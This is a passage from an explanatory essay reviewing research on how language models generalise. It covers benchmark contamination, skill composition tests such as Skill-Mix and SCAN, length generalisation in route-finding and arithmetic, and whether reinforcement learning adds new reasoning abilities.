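Later in 2025, researchers at Cognizant reported an error-free 20-disk solution, more than a million moves long. They split the job into single moves and chose each one by a vote among repeated answers from a small OpenAI model. The prompt supplied the strategy. The result suggests that the earlier attempts failed largely because the models couldn't carry out a long procedure reliably, and that a suitable system around a model can correct such failures.

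### Training models from scratch

None of these researchers could see what their models had trained on. A group at Arizona State University avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) by training language models from scratch in DataAlchemy, an artificial environment where the researchers control every training example. They trained the models to write out their reasoning step by step (a "chain of thought"), then tested them on problems that differed from the training data in task, length or format.

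If the familiar task is addition, a change of task might be subtraction, a change of length might be a sum with more steps, and a change of format might be the same sum in a differently worded prompt. The written reasoning became unreliable under all three kinds of change, and the researchers call it "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They conclude that models produce reasoning that resembles their training examples, and that it works as long as the problem is similar enough to those examples.

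Critics can reply that this is weak evidence about large models. When a network is trained only on a few artificial tasks, nothing in its training requires it to learn anything broader. Li and Webb found with their pattern games that variety can change what a network learns, and a frontier model has trained on vastly more varied text. The experiment shows that step-by-step reasoning doesn't by itself make a model general, but tests on small models with narrow training can't settle the dispute over whether a large and varied training set does.

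### One procedure in words, graphs and code

Another kind of alteration changes how a problem is written but not the problem itself. One example is the problem of ordering a set of jobs when some must wait for others. A tester could present it as a story about a kitchen, a list of links between numbered points (a graph), or a piece of code. The same procedure solves all three, so a model that has learned it from code should be able to use it on the story.

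*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tested this with matched problems presented as code, graphs and ordinary language. Training on code or graphs alone did not reliably help with the same problems in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning first on the symbolic versions and then on the ordinary-language ones substantially improved results across several models and tasks.

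The finding supports the view that each ability needs its own training data, because the models still had to practise on worded problems before they could solve them well. The researchers say that people can often make the same transfer after few or no examples. They leave open whether training on many more representations at once would help. Supporters of varied training would expect it to, and frontier models are trained on far more than three representations.

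An earlier study, *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?* (2024), found that what models learned from training on graph problems carried over fairly well when the wording, the numbers or the type of graph changed. It carried over worst from small graphs to large ones, and models also struggled to use it on realistic problems with an underlying network. Mirzadeh and colleagues had similar trouble when they fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 school problems with one extra clause. It got slightly better at those but worse at problems with two extra clauses.

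### When the familiar test has leaked

Contamination distorts all comparisons between a familiar test and an altered one. Suppose a model can solve 80% of a type of problem and remembers the answers to half of the rest from its training data. It scores 90% on the familiar test and 80% on the altered one, where the remembered answers no longer help. The ten-point drop makes the skill look fragile, even though it is equally good on both tests.

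A leading benchmark can be badly misleading, as OpenAI found in an audit of SWE-bench Verified that it published in February 2026. The benchmark is a set of 500 real programming problems on which the leading developers competed. In each problem, a model has to repair a piece of software, and automatic tests check the repair. According to The Decoder's account of the audit, frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set.

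The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only the original programmer's repair, a model that has memorised that repair will pass, while one that produces a different but correct repair will fail. A higher score on such a problem can reflect memory rather than skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

Human scores can sometimes reveal contamination. Shojaee and colleagues tested models on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 problems, which suggests that these were if anything easier, but the models scored lower on them. The most likely reason is that the 2024 problems and their answers had been online longer and had got into the training data, although the researchers also mention that the 2025 problems may require more complex reasoning.

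### People also find unfamiliar versions harder

Most people who can add in base 10 would be slower in base 9 and make more mistakes, at least at first. A fair test therefore needs to measure people on both versions and ask whether the model's drop is larger than theirs:

excess drop = (model's familiar score − its altered score) − (people's familiar score − their altered score)

GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 60 points between base 10 and base 9. If people's accuracy fell from 99% to 85% under the same conditions (an invented figure), GPT-4's drop would still be much larger, by about 46 points. If theirs fell to 50%, the difference would be only about 11 points.

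Wu and colleagues had no human scores, but they offer a plausible hypothesis that people might do worse on the altered tasks if they were short of time, and could succeed if they had time to think and check their work. They also acknowledge that the altered tasks may be slightly harder, since sums in base 9 have more digits on average. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that new names would hardly affect a schoolchild who understood a problem, but they did not test any children.

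The test conditions matter as much as the scores. A person solving an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi normally has the disks in view, while the models had to write out 255 moves and keep track of the disks in text. Shojaee and colleagues didn't let models run programs because they wanted to measure reasoning rather than tool use, so the fair human comparison is someone with a pencil and plenty of paper. Many people would surely make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves, and few of us would conclude from it that they didn't understand the puzzle.

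Lewis and Mitchell's scrambled-alphabet puzzles are better evidence. People still did well on them, so difficulty alone can't explain the GPT models' drop in performance. But those models came before the current reasoning models, which may do better on unfamiliar versions, as o1 did in McCoy and colleagues' tests.

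## Do learned skills combine in ways never shown?

Most useful work requires several skills at once. The pear problem, for example, takes reading, adding and multiplying by a price. A model that could only combine skills in ways it had trained on would fail at much of this work, because even a short list of skills has more combinations than a dataset can hold. A model that succeeds on combinations missing from its training data can't be recalling whole cases, so its success is good evidence that it has learned general procedures.

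### More combinations than sentences

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) makes an argument from the number of possible skill combinations. The number of ways to choose *k* skills from a list of *N* grows roughly with the *k*-th power of *N*, so for large *N* it soon exceeds the size of any training set as *k* increases. If a model can handle even 10% of the combinations, and its training data contained far fewer, it must have learned to handle some that it never saw.

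Skill-Mix, a test from later in 2023, uses 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 topics, such as gardening and duelling. There are 101 × 100 × 99 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 166,650 ways to choose three skills, and each can go with any topic.

| Skills combined (*k*) | Sets of skills | Sets of skills with a topic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,050 | 505,000 |
| 3 | 166,650 | 17 million |
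| 4 | 4 million | 408 million |
| 5 | 79 million | 8 billion |
| 6 | 1.3 billion | 127 billion |

RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, has at most about 50 billion sentences. Even if each one illustrated a different combination of six skills and a topic, more than half of the combinations would be missing.

Arora and Goyal also explain why ordinary training might teach a model to combine skills. Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of passages. Making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable part of the loss, so suppose the larger model misunderstands only 5%. If the passages are joined in pairs, and a pair counts as a failure when the model misunderstands either half, the larger model fails on about 10% of pairs. It therefore does as well on pairs as the smaller model did on single passages, although each pair requires twice as many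 skills. They use this kind of reasoning to prove that a tenfold increase makes a model at least as good at pairs of skills as it was at single skills, and that another tenfold increase extends this to sets of four.

The proof assumes that the model's misunderstandings rise and fall with its avoidable loss, and that each passage requires a random set of skills. The conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption, because if almost every passage combines skills in a new way, a model can predict new text well only by handling new combinations. Real writing is less random, since recipes use much the same skills every time, as do legal contracts. Researchers therefore also need to test models directly.

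### Six skills in five sentences

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) picked *k* skills and a topic at random and asked a model to illustrate all the skills in a text on that topic. The text could have at most *k* − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence had to illustrate two skills. For example, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. It wrote about a duellist who boasts that his victory is as certain as an object's fall and that he could only lose on uneven ground. When the researchers tried some four-skill tasks themselves, they averaged more than seven minutes per task.

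GPT-4 graded the texts, and each model had three attempts at each combination. The table gives the share of combinations for which at least one attempt got full marks.

| Skills combined | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, strictest version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |

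The strictest version gives no credit for a skill that the text mentions by name, and it leaves out 17 skills that are common in web text.

Yu and colleagues then estimated how many of these combinations GPT-4 could have seen. In RedPajama, each remaining skill appears in at most 1.44% of the text on average, and each topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of times that a particular set of five skills appears with a particular topic is at most:

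50 billion × 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 ≈ 0.07

So at most 7% of the five-skill combinations would be in the data. GPT-4 got full marks on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, at least 5 of those 12 percentage points came from new ones. For six skills, the data would contain at most 0.1% of the combinations, and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all its successes would be on new combinations. But the same calculation gives almost five appearances for each four-skill combination, so GPT-4's 48% success rate on four skills doesn't prove that it can combine skills in new ways.

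The estimate for five skills depends heavily on the size of GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not disclosed. If it contained ten times as much text as RedPajama, the 7% would become 70% and the argument would fail. The argument for six skills would survive, since 0.1% would become only 1%. Both estimates also assume that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. The percentages of successful texts also come from a small sample. Yu and colleagues tested 100 combinations of each size, and by chance only about 39 of the five-skill sets and 32 of the six-skill sets would contain none of the 17 common skills. If the 12% and 8% were calculated from only those sets, they represent about five and three combinations.

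A follow-up experiment provides better evidence because the researchers controlled part of the training. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the small model LLaMA-2-13B on about 14,000 texts written by GPT-4, each illustrating one, two or three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers then tested whether the model could combine other skills, such as logic and common sense, which had appeared only one at a time in the fine-tuning data.

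| Skills combined | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on single skills only | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on one, two and three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

Training on single skills hardly helped the model combine three, so its improvement at combining three came from training on combinations. This improvement also carried over from literary skills to logical ones, which suggests the model learned something about combining skills in general. However, the improvement was small for four skills and almost zero for five.

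Skill-Mix tests a fairly loose kind of combination. A writer can put a metaphor in one clause and a red herring in the next, and neither depends on the other. In arithmetic or planning, by contrast, each step uses the result of the one before, so a single mistake can make the final answer wrong.

### Jump, jump twice and jump around

The question of whether neural networks can combine what they learn long predates language models. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", because both thoughts have the same parts and structure. They argued that a system that manipulates symbols by rules gets this ability automatically, but a neural network might learn one sentence without the other unless its designers made it imitate such a system.

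In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands. A network reads a command such as "walk twice and turn left" and writes out the actions. The test separates three things that people often call composition:

| What was new in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Combinations: ordinary commands that a random split had kept out of training | Over 99% |
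| Length: commands that needed 24 or more actions, after training on at most 22 | About 21% |
| A basic element: commands that combined "jump" with other words, after training on "jump" only by itself | About 1% |

In the last and most striking result, networks that had learned to jump and to walk twice couldn't jump twice. A child who understood "twice" would be able to apply it to a newly learned verb.

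In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a standard transformer could solve this problem if its training required it to combine new words. They trained it on a long series of small invented languages, each with a few example phrases, and changed the meanings of the words every time. In one language "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" "three times", so "dax fep" meant three red circles. The network could not memorise the meanings, so it had to work them out from the examples and combine them. It did about as well as people on a test of this kind. A version trained for SCAN made errors on fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands but still got all of the longer commands wrong.

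Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a network doesn't automatically combine what it has learned, but this one was trained to do so without a built-in symbol system. Its training was designed for that purpose, and it is unclear how far training on ordinary text has the same effect.

### Facts learned in separate places

Facts can be hard to recombine too. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Given the name, the models could complete the sentence, but they couldn't say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

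The training loss may explain this. Training on the sentence raises the probability of "*Abyssal Melodies*" after "Uriah Hawthorne", but doesn't reward the model for predicting the name from the title. Models can easily reverse the fact when it is in the prompt, so they can do the logic but have trouble retrieving the fact from the weights. A reasoning model might get round this by listing likely celebrities and recalling each one's parents, since that is the direction it learned.

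Treutlein and colleagues found a much more flexible use of training data in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and "City 50337", which no document identified. A fine-tuned model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, such as what people there eat, without writing out its reasoning first. To do this, the model had to combine distances from many documents with what it already knew about France. The ability was unreliable, especially in the smaller model and when the hidden fact was complicated.

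The two results are compatible if a model makes the connections that help it predict its training text. Identifying the city as Paris helps it predict every new distance, but knowing the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* from its title doesn't help it predict anything in the training set. This fits the compression argument, but neither experiment tested it directly.

### Multiplying longer numbers

*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Dziri and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that language models combine steps badly. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by the school method takes nine single-digit multiplications, plus carrying and adding, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. GPT-4 could multiply any two single digits, but when it answered directly, its accuracy fell from 59% on three-digit numbers to 4% on four-digit numbers.

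Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. The model did very well on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but almost always failed on larger ones. Correct answers were more common when parts of the calculation had appeared in the training data. The researchers concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen rather than applying a general method.

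These models are now out of date, and part of the weakness has gone. In September 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that o1 could multiply numbers of up to nine digits fairly well, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four. Step-by-step reasoning had raised the limit, but o1 still failed on longer numbers.

### Shortest routes on unfamiliar maps

Larger numbers bring both new combinations and greater length, so multiplication tests can't easily separate the two. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* by training small transformers from scratch to find shortest routes on maps.

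The training map was a grid of 50 × 40 points with some of the connections blocked. The experiment had three stages.

1. In pretraining, a model learned from random walks on all the maps, including those for the later tests. This taught it which points were neighbours.
2. In fine-tuning, it learned from shortest routes on the training map only. The prompt gave a start and an end, and the answer was a series of moves such as "east, south, east", with no reasoning beforehand.
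3. In the test, it had to find shortest routes between new pairs of points, on the training map or on other maps whose points were all different.

On the other maps, the best-trained model found a shortest route more than 90% of the time, as long as the route was no longer than those in training. Any shortest route counted as correct. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, which describes the same kind of experiment, compares this to someone who learns to walk the shortest way around New York and can then do it in Paris with a map. But the model gets no map in the prompt, so it is more like someone who has wandered around Paris for years but has never had to take the shortest route. Still, the fine-tuning data contained no route on the other maps, so the model must have learned something about shortest routes that didn't depend on particular places.

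Routes longer than those in training were much harder for the model, even on the map it knew best. This could be because a longer route is more likely to include a section the model can't solve, or because the model can solve every section but fails to join them. To find out which, the researchers split each long route into two halves of familiar length and tested the model on the halves and the whole.

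| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the whole route | 77% | 53% |
| Solved both halves separately | 85% | 80% |
| Solved the whole route, if it could solve both halves | 81% | 59% |

In the longer group, the model solved both halves of 80% of routes. It found the whole route in 59% of those cases, or 47% of all routes. It also found the whole route in another 6% of all routes despite failing on at least one half, which brings the total to 53%. Compared with the shorter group, the model's success rate on both halves was only 5 points lower, but its success rate on the whole route when it could solve both halves was 22 points lower. So most of the decline came from joining the halves. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability, meaning that the model applies the rule correctly for a while but can't keep doing so.

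The split also makes the task easier by giving the model a point halfway along a shortest route, which it must find for itself in the full problem. Some failures on the full problem may therefore come from choosing the wrong general direction rather than from joining good sections badly.

### What helped with longer routes

Tong and colleagues tried several ways to improve the model's performance on 30-step routes. When they added routes of 32 or 34 steps to the training data, success rose to nearly 90%, although the additions made up only about 1% of the data. Routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even at 12% of the data, and routes of 80 steps made the model worse. However, once the training data includes routes of 32 or 34 steps, a 30-step route is no longer longer than those the model has seen. The result supports the view that each ability needs its own training data, although here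 the amount was very small.

Letting the model produce ten routes and keeping the shortest raised its success at every route length, but success still fell as routes got longer. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but never produced a model that beat the best one trained on demonstrations.

The choice of training examples also affected success on new maps. With the same small number of training examples, training on many different pairs of points with one route each gave 94% success, while fewer pairs with 32 routes each gave 82%. Including many different points also mattered more than pairing each point with many others. Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight language model on about 1,000 mathematics problems from a category called "gain". Accuracy rose from 70% to 82% with problems that covered as many sets of operations as possible,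 but only to 74% with more problems for each set and 72% with ten solutions to each problem.

These are small models that answer without reasoning, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial task limits what can be concluded about practical systems. But larger models have long had trouble with length too. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) reported that making models bigger was probably not enough to teach them to solve arithmetic problems of every length. Reasoning models still fail as puzzles get larger, as in the tests by Shojaee and colleagues. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that they tend to get further on puzzles with a repeating pattern, such as the Tower of Hanoi, possibly because continuing a pattern is easier than searching for a solution.

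### Hiding the finished work

Some researchers think the usual way of reasoning step by step causes part of the problem. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) notes that writing out intermediate steps helps with harder problems but does not produce near-perfect results on longer versions of simple tasks. It instead proposes running the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems, so that the network can learn one step and reuse it.

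Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, keep the written steps but limit which of them the model can see. In ordinary reasoning, everything the model writes stays in one growing text. A recursive model starts a new text for each part of the problem and returns only the answer to that part. One of their examples is add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result counts.

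1. The model starts with the whole expression and needs the value of square(double(2)), so it opens a new text for that part.
2. There it needs double(2), so it opens another text, works out 4 and returns it.
3. Back in the second text, it squares 4 to get 16, keeps the last digit and returns 6.
4. In the first text, it adds 1 and gets 7. It never sees the work from the other two texts.

The researchers trained both kinds of model on the same calculations. The recursive model needed fewer examples to do well on new problems like those in training, but the ordinary one caught up with enough data. The ordinary model's accuracy collapsed on calculations only modestly longer than those in training, while the recursive model stayed accurate on much longer ones.

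Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse to shortcuts. Suppose that in the training problems an earlier result, still visible in the text, always equals the final answer. The ordinary model can copy that number instead of calculating, and it will be right until it meets a longer problem in which the two numbers differ. The recursive model has no access to that number, so it has to learn the calculation. Yang and colleagues prove that an ordinary model could also represent the correct rule, but that a learner biased towards the simplest rule that fits its data may learn the shortcut instead.

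This matters for the compression argument because the shortest rule that fits the examples may be the wrong one. It also matters for current systems because developers already have them give parts of a job to copies of themselves with separate contexts, much as Cognizant split the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into single moves.

### New elements and distant combinations

Whether a model can use a new basic element seems to depend on whether it has some other way to learn what the element is. The route-finding models used unfamiliar points successfully because pretraining had taught them which points were neighbours. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the model had practised each logical skill separately before it had to combine them. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network learned new words from examples in the prompt. The earlier networks had learned "jump" by itself but still couldn't combine it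 with anything, so training also has to show the model that elements of that kind are interchangeable.

Some new combinations are also much further from the training data than others. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, studied this using short programs made from a few operations, such as adding, multiplying and taking a sine. A transformer received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a program that turned each input into its output. The researchers listed every program with up to six operations and mapped them so that programs with similar structures were close together. They trained a model on programs from the central 80% of this map and tested it on the outer 20%. Its performance fell by more than 30%, although the outer programs used the same operations.

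More computing improved performance, but only by a fixed amount each time the computing was multiplied by a given factor. Compared with training on programs chosen for variety in either structure or behaviour alone, training on programs that varied in both raised the share of unfamiliar problems solved at the first attempt from about 10% to about 19%. In this experiment, a model could recombine familiar operations, but it did worse as the structure of the program became less familiar. The over-90% success on new maps and the near-perfect results on SCAN's random split were for combinations built in much the same way as those in training.

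Another approach is to turn an unfamiliar task into a new combination of familiar things. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a network that has learned the paths of cannonballs fired at speeds from 30 to 60 and must predict the path at 65. An ordinary network tends to predict a path much like the one for 60, so its predicted shot falls short. The paper's method instead trains a network on pairs of paths to predict how a path changes when the speed changes, for example from 45 to 50. To predict the path at 65, the network starts with the known path for 60 and applies the change for an extra 5. It is familiar with both that path and changes of that size, but has not seen them combined.

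They apply the same idea to length by building a longer task from a shorter one plus a further step, and report that this clearly outperforms existing methods. But the approach only works if tasks outside the training range are related to each other in the same way as those inside it. If the air began to affect the cannonball differently above a speed of 60, the change learned between 45 and 50 would give the wrong path for 65.

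## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out old ones?

Demonstrations can show a model solutions it would never have written, but reinforcement learning can reward only solutions the model writes itself. Reasoning models such as o1 became much better at mathematics and programming after reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether it gave them new abilities or made them more reliable at using what they had learned in pretraining.

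If reinforcement learning only brings out old abilities, the pretraining data limit what it can achieve. Most experiments on this question use open models much smaller than the leading ones, and many use artificial tasks.

### How a reward changes a model

Suppose a developer gives a model a mathematics problem whose answer is 24. The model writes 16 attempts, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it ends in 24 and 0 if it doesn't. A common algorithm called GRPO then compares the attempts with one another. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, gives its central formula:

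advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so an attempt with two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as one with a sound argument.

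When all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.16% chance of solving it at least once in 16. AlphaZero didn't have this difficulty with Go because one side wins every game, so even random play produced some moves to reward.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) measured the effect on a toy task in which a model had to apply four text operations in a row, such as rotating or shifting the letters. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. Supervised training on combined operations brought it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as much training in total.

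### Counting what a model could already solve

Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct, can reveal abilities that a model rarely uses. Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Afterwards it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

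| Attempts at each problem | 1 | 5 | 10 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16% | 46% | 58% | Over 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model looks almost three times as good with one attempt, but the original model is ahead with ten because it sometimes solves the second problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems that involve pictures. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the original "base models" overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the largest base model solved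 about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

The base model could also solve almost every competition problem that its trained version could. In one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. On the only two problems checked, the trained model's solutions resembled those the base model was most likely to write, judging by the probabilities the base model assigned to them.

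Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helped the models find solutions they could already produce, and made some rarer solutions disappear. With distillation, by contrast, a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was given, presumably because the demonstrations contained methods new to it.

### Lucky guesses and problems with no room to improve

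With many attempts, a model can get an answer right by chance. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had correctly answered 25 of the hardest school problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt used sound reasoning. The same was true of five of the six clear cases among AIME problems. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess will almost never pass the automatic tests. So lucky guesses probably explain little of the result, although the hand-checked samples were small.

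Reinforcement learning also makes a model's attempts more alike, so each extra attempt helps less. To test this, the researchers raised the temperature of the trained models until their output was as varied as the base models' output. The trained models' pass@k improved slightly but still fell behind that of the base models.

A more serious problem is the choice of test. If a base model can solve nearly every problem in 256 attempts, no training could raise its pass@256 by much. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the negative results hold only for tasks on which the base model already does well when given many attempts.

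It is also debatable whether a model "has" an ability that appears once in 500 attempts. That rate may be enough for a programmer who can discard the 499 failures with automatic tests, but it is useless to someone who needs advice and can't check it. Reinforcement learning makes the rare success common. In Sutton's terms, it supplies evaluation and retention, even if all the variation comes from pretraining.

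### Longer training and help from a teacher

The models in the comparison by Yue and colleagues may not have trained for long enough to discover anything. Giving a model 32 attempts at each training problem instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still overtook it. The researchers left open whether much more training would change the result.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* describes a much longer run of about 16,000 GPU hours. It started from a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and used 136,000 problems from five fields. Single-attempt success rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. But single-attempt success can rise because a model has gained new abilities or because it uses old ones more reliably. The model had also practised in all of these fields, so the gains don't show that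 training in one field improves performance in untrained ones.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) did raise pass@256 above the base model's in several model families. The training first uses repeated attempts to find problems at or beyond the limit of what a model can solve. A teacher then provides guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning makes the model better at using what it was taught. But the new methods came from the teacher, so the result is partly about demonstrations.

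### Rewarding combined skills

Yuan and colleagues looked for new abilities using a task the model could not have seen in pretraining. They invented functions that change a string of letters and gave them uninformative names such as func_16. One function might reverse a string and another repeat it, so applying them in turn changes "cat" to "tac" and then to "tactac".

The experiment in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* had two stages. The researchers first put each function's definition in the prompt and taught a model with 8 billion weights the functions separately, by fine-tuning it on its own correct attempts. They then hid the definitions, so the model had to rely on what it had learned about each function, and trained it further in different ways.

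Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those but did not teach it to combine them. When the training included problems with two functions, accuracy on problems with three rose from near zero to about 30%, and on problems with four to about 15%, although the model had never practised on problems that long. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the combined problems did not produce these gains.

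The pass@k results depended on difficulty. On problems with one function, and to a lesser extent with two, the model from before reinforcement learning caught up as the number of attempts grew, as in the work by Yue and colleagues. With three or more functions, the model trained with reinforcement learning stayed well ahead.

The skill of combining steps also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle where the player uses arithmetic to make a target number from given numbers (for example, 95 + 18 − 14 = 99). The model had already learned the basics of Countdown but had never been rewarded for solving it. This transfer is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach something general, although both tasks are small and artificial.

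Greater reliability might explain part of the gain. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 200-step problem about once in 1.4 billion attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time will complete it in 13% of attempts. At any practical value of *k*, the first model would appear unable to solve the problem even though it can. But reliability can't be the whole explanation, because training on single functions also improved the individual steps and did not help with combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills much more than practice on the separate skills improved performance on combined tasks.

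The effect also appears in ordinary mathematics and in somewhat larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. It then tested models on chains of three problems:

| Weights in the model | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original problems | 40% | 46% | 70% | 58% |
| Trained on two-part problems | 69% | 74% | 80% | 78% |

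Some combinations can still be much harder for models than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked models as they learned Countdown by reinforcement learning. The models learned to solve larger puzzles than those in training, and puzzles whose solutions had unfamiliar structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (8 + 4) × (9 − 7) before deeply nested ones, and remained weak on expressions with most of the calculation on the right, such as 9 − (8 ÷ (6 − 2)), possibly because a model writing from left to right must write the 9 before it has worked out the rest.

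### Does the model need to combine skills already?

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can extend the skill of combining steps but can't create it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of small algebra problems, passing each answer on to the next. If their fine-tuning data had included two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved results on chains of three to five parts. If it had included none, results did not improve, even though the models could solve each part separately. The paper notes that this result conflicts with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

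The difference may come from how often each model earned a reward. Yuan and colleagues included two-function problems in the reinforcement learning, which their model could probably solve sometimes. *Select and Improve* started with problems that had three or more parts. A model with no practice in combining parts might never solve these, and so would have nothing to learn from.

The result in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) is harder to explain this way. Models with 4 to 32 billion weights were trained to write short programs that transform coloured grids. A few demonstrations that couldn't be solved by a shortcut taught the models to combine operations, but ten times as many demonstrations that allowed shortcuts did not. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

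*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) attributes the mixed results to what the model knew before reinforcement learning. When fine-tuning had taught a model enough of the basic skills, it still outperformed its pre-reinforcement-learning version when both had hundreds of attempts. The earlier version caught up within 32 attempts if the model had memorised the combined task without learning those skills.

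But knowing the basic steps may not be enough either. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used an artificial grammar in which a model shortens strings by applying simple rules. With reinforcement learning, the model learned to apply several rules in one step and reused these larger steps, but only if pretraining had taught it to use the rules as part of a procedure, rather than just one at a time.

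### A model whose whole training is known

Most of these experiments started from models whose pretraining data the researchers couldn't fully inspect. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, instead trained small models, each with 100 million weights, from scratch on arithmetic stories set in places such as zoos and schools. In the first experiment, they pretrained the models on problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning on easier or harder problems. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

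| Operations needed in the test | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Solved nearly everything within 128 attempts | Better on the first attempt, no gain in pass@128 |
| 11 to 14 | Solved some problems within 128 attempts | Higher pass@128 |
| 15 to 20 | Solved almost nothing | Higher pass@128 |

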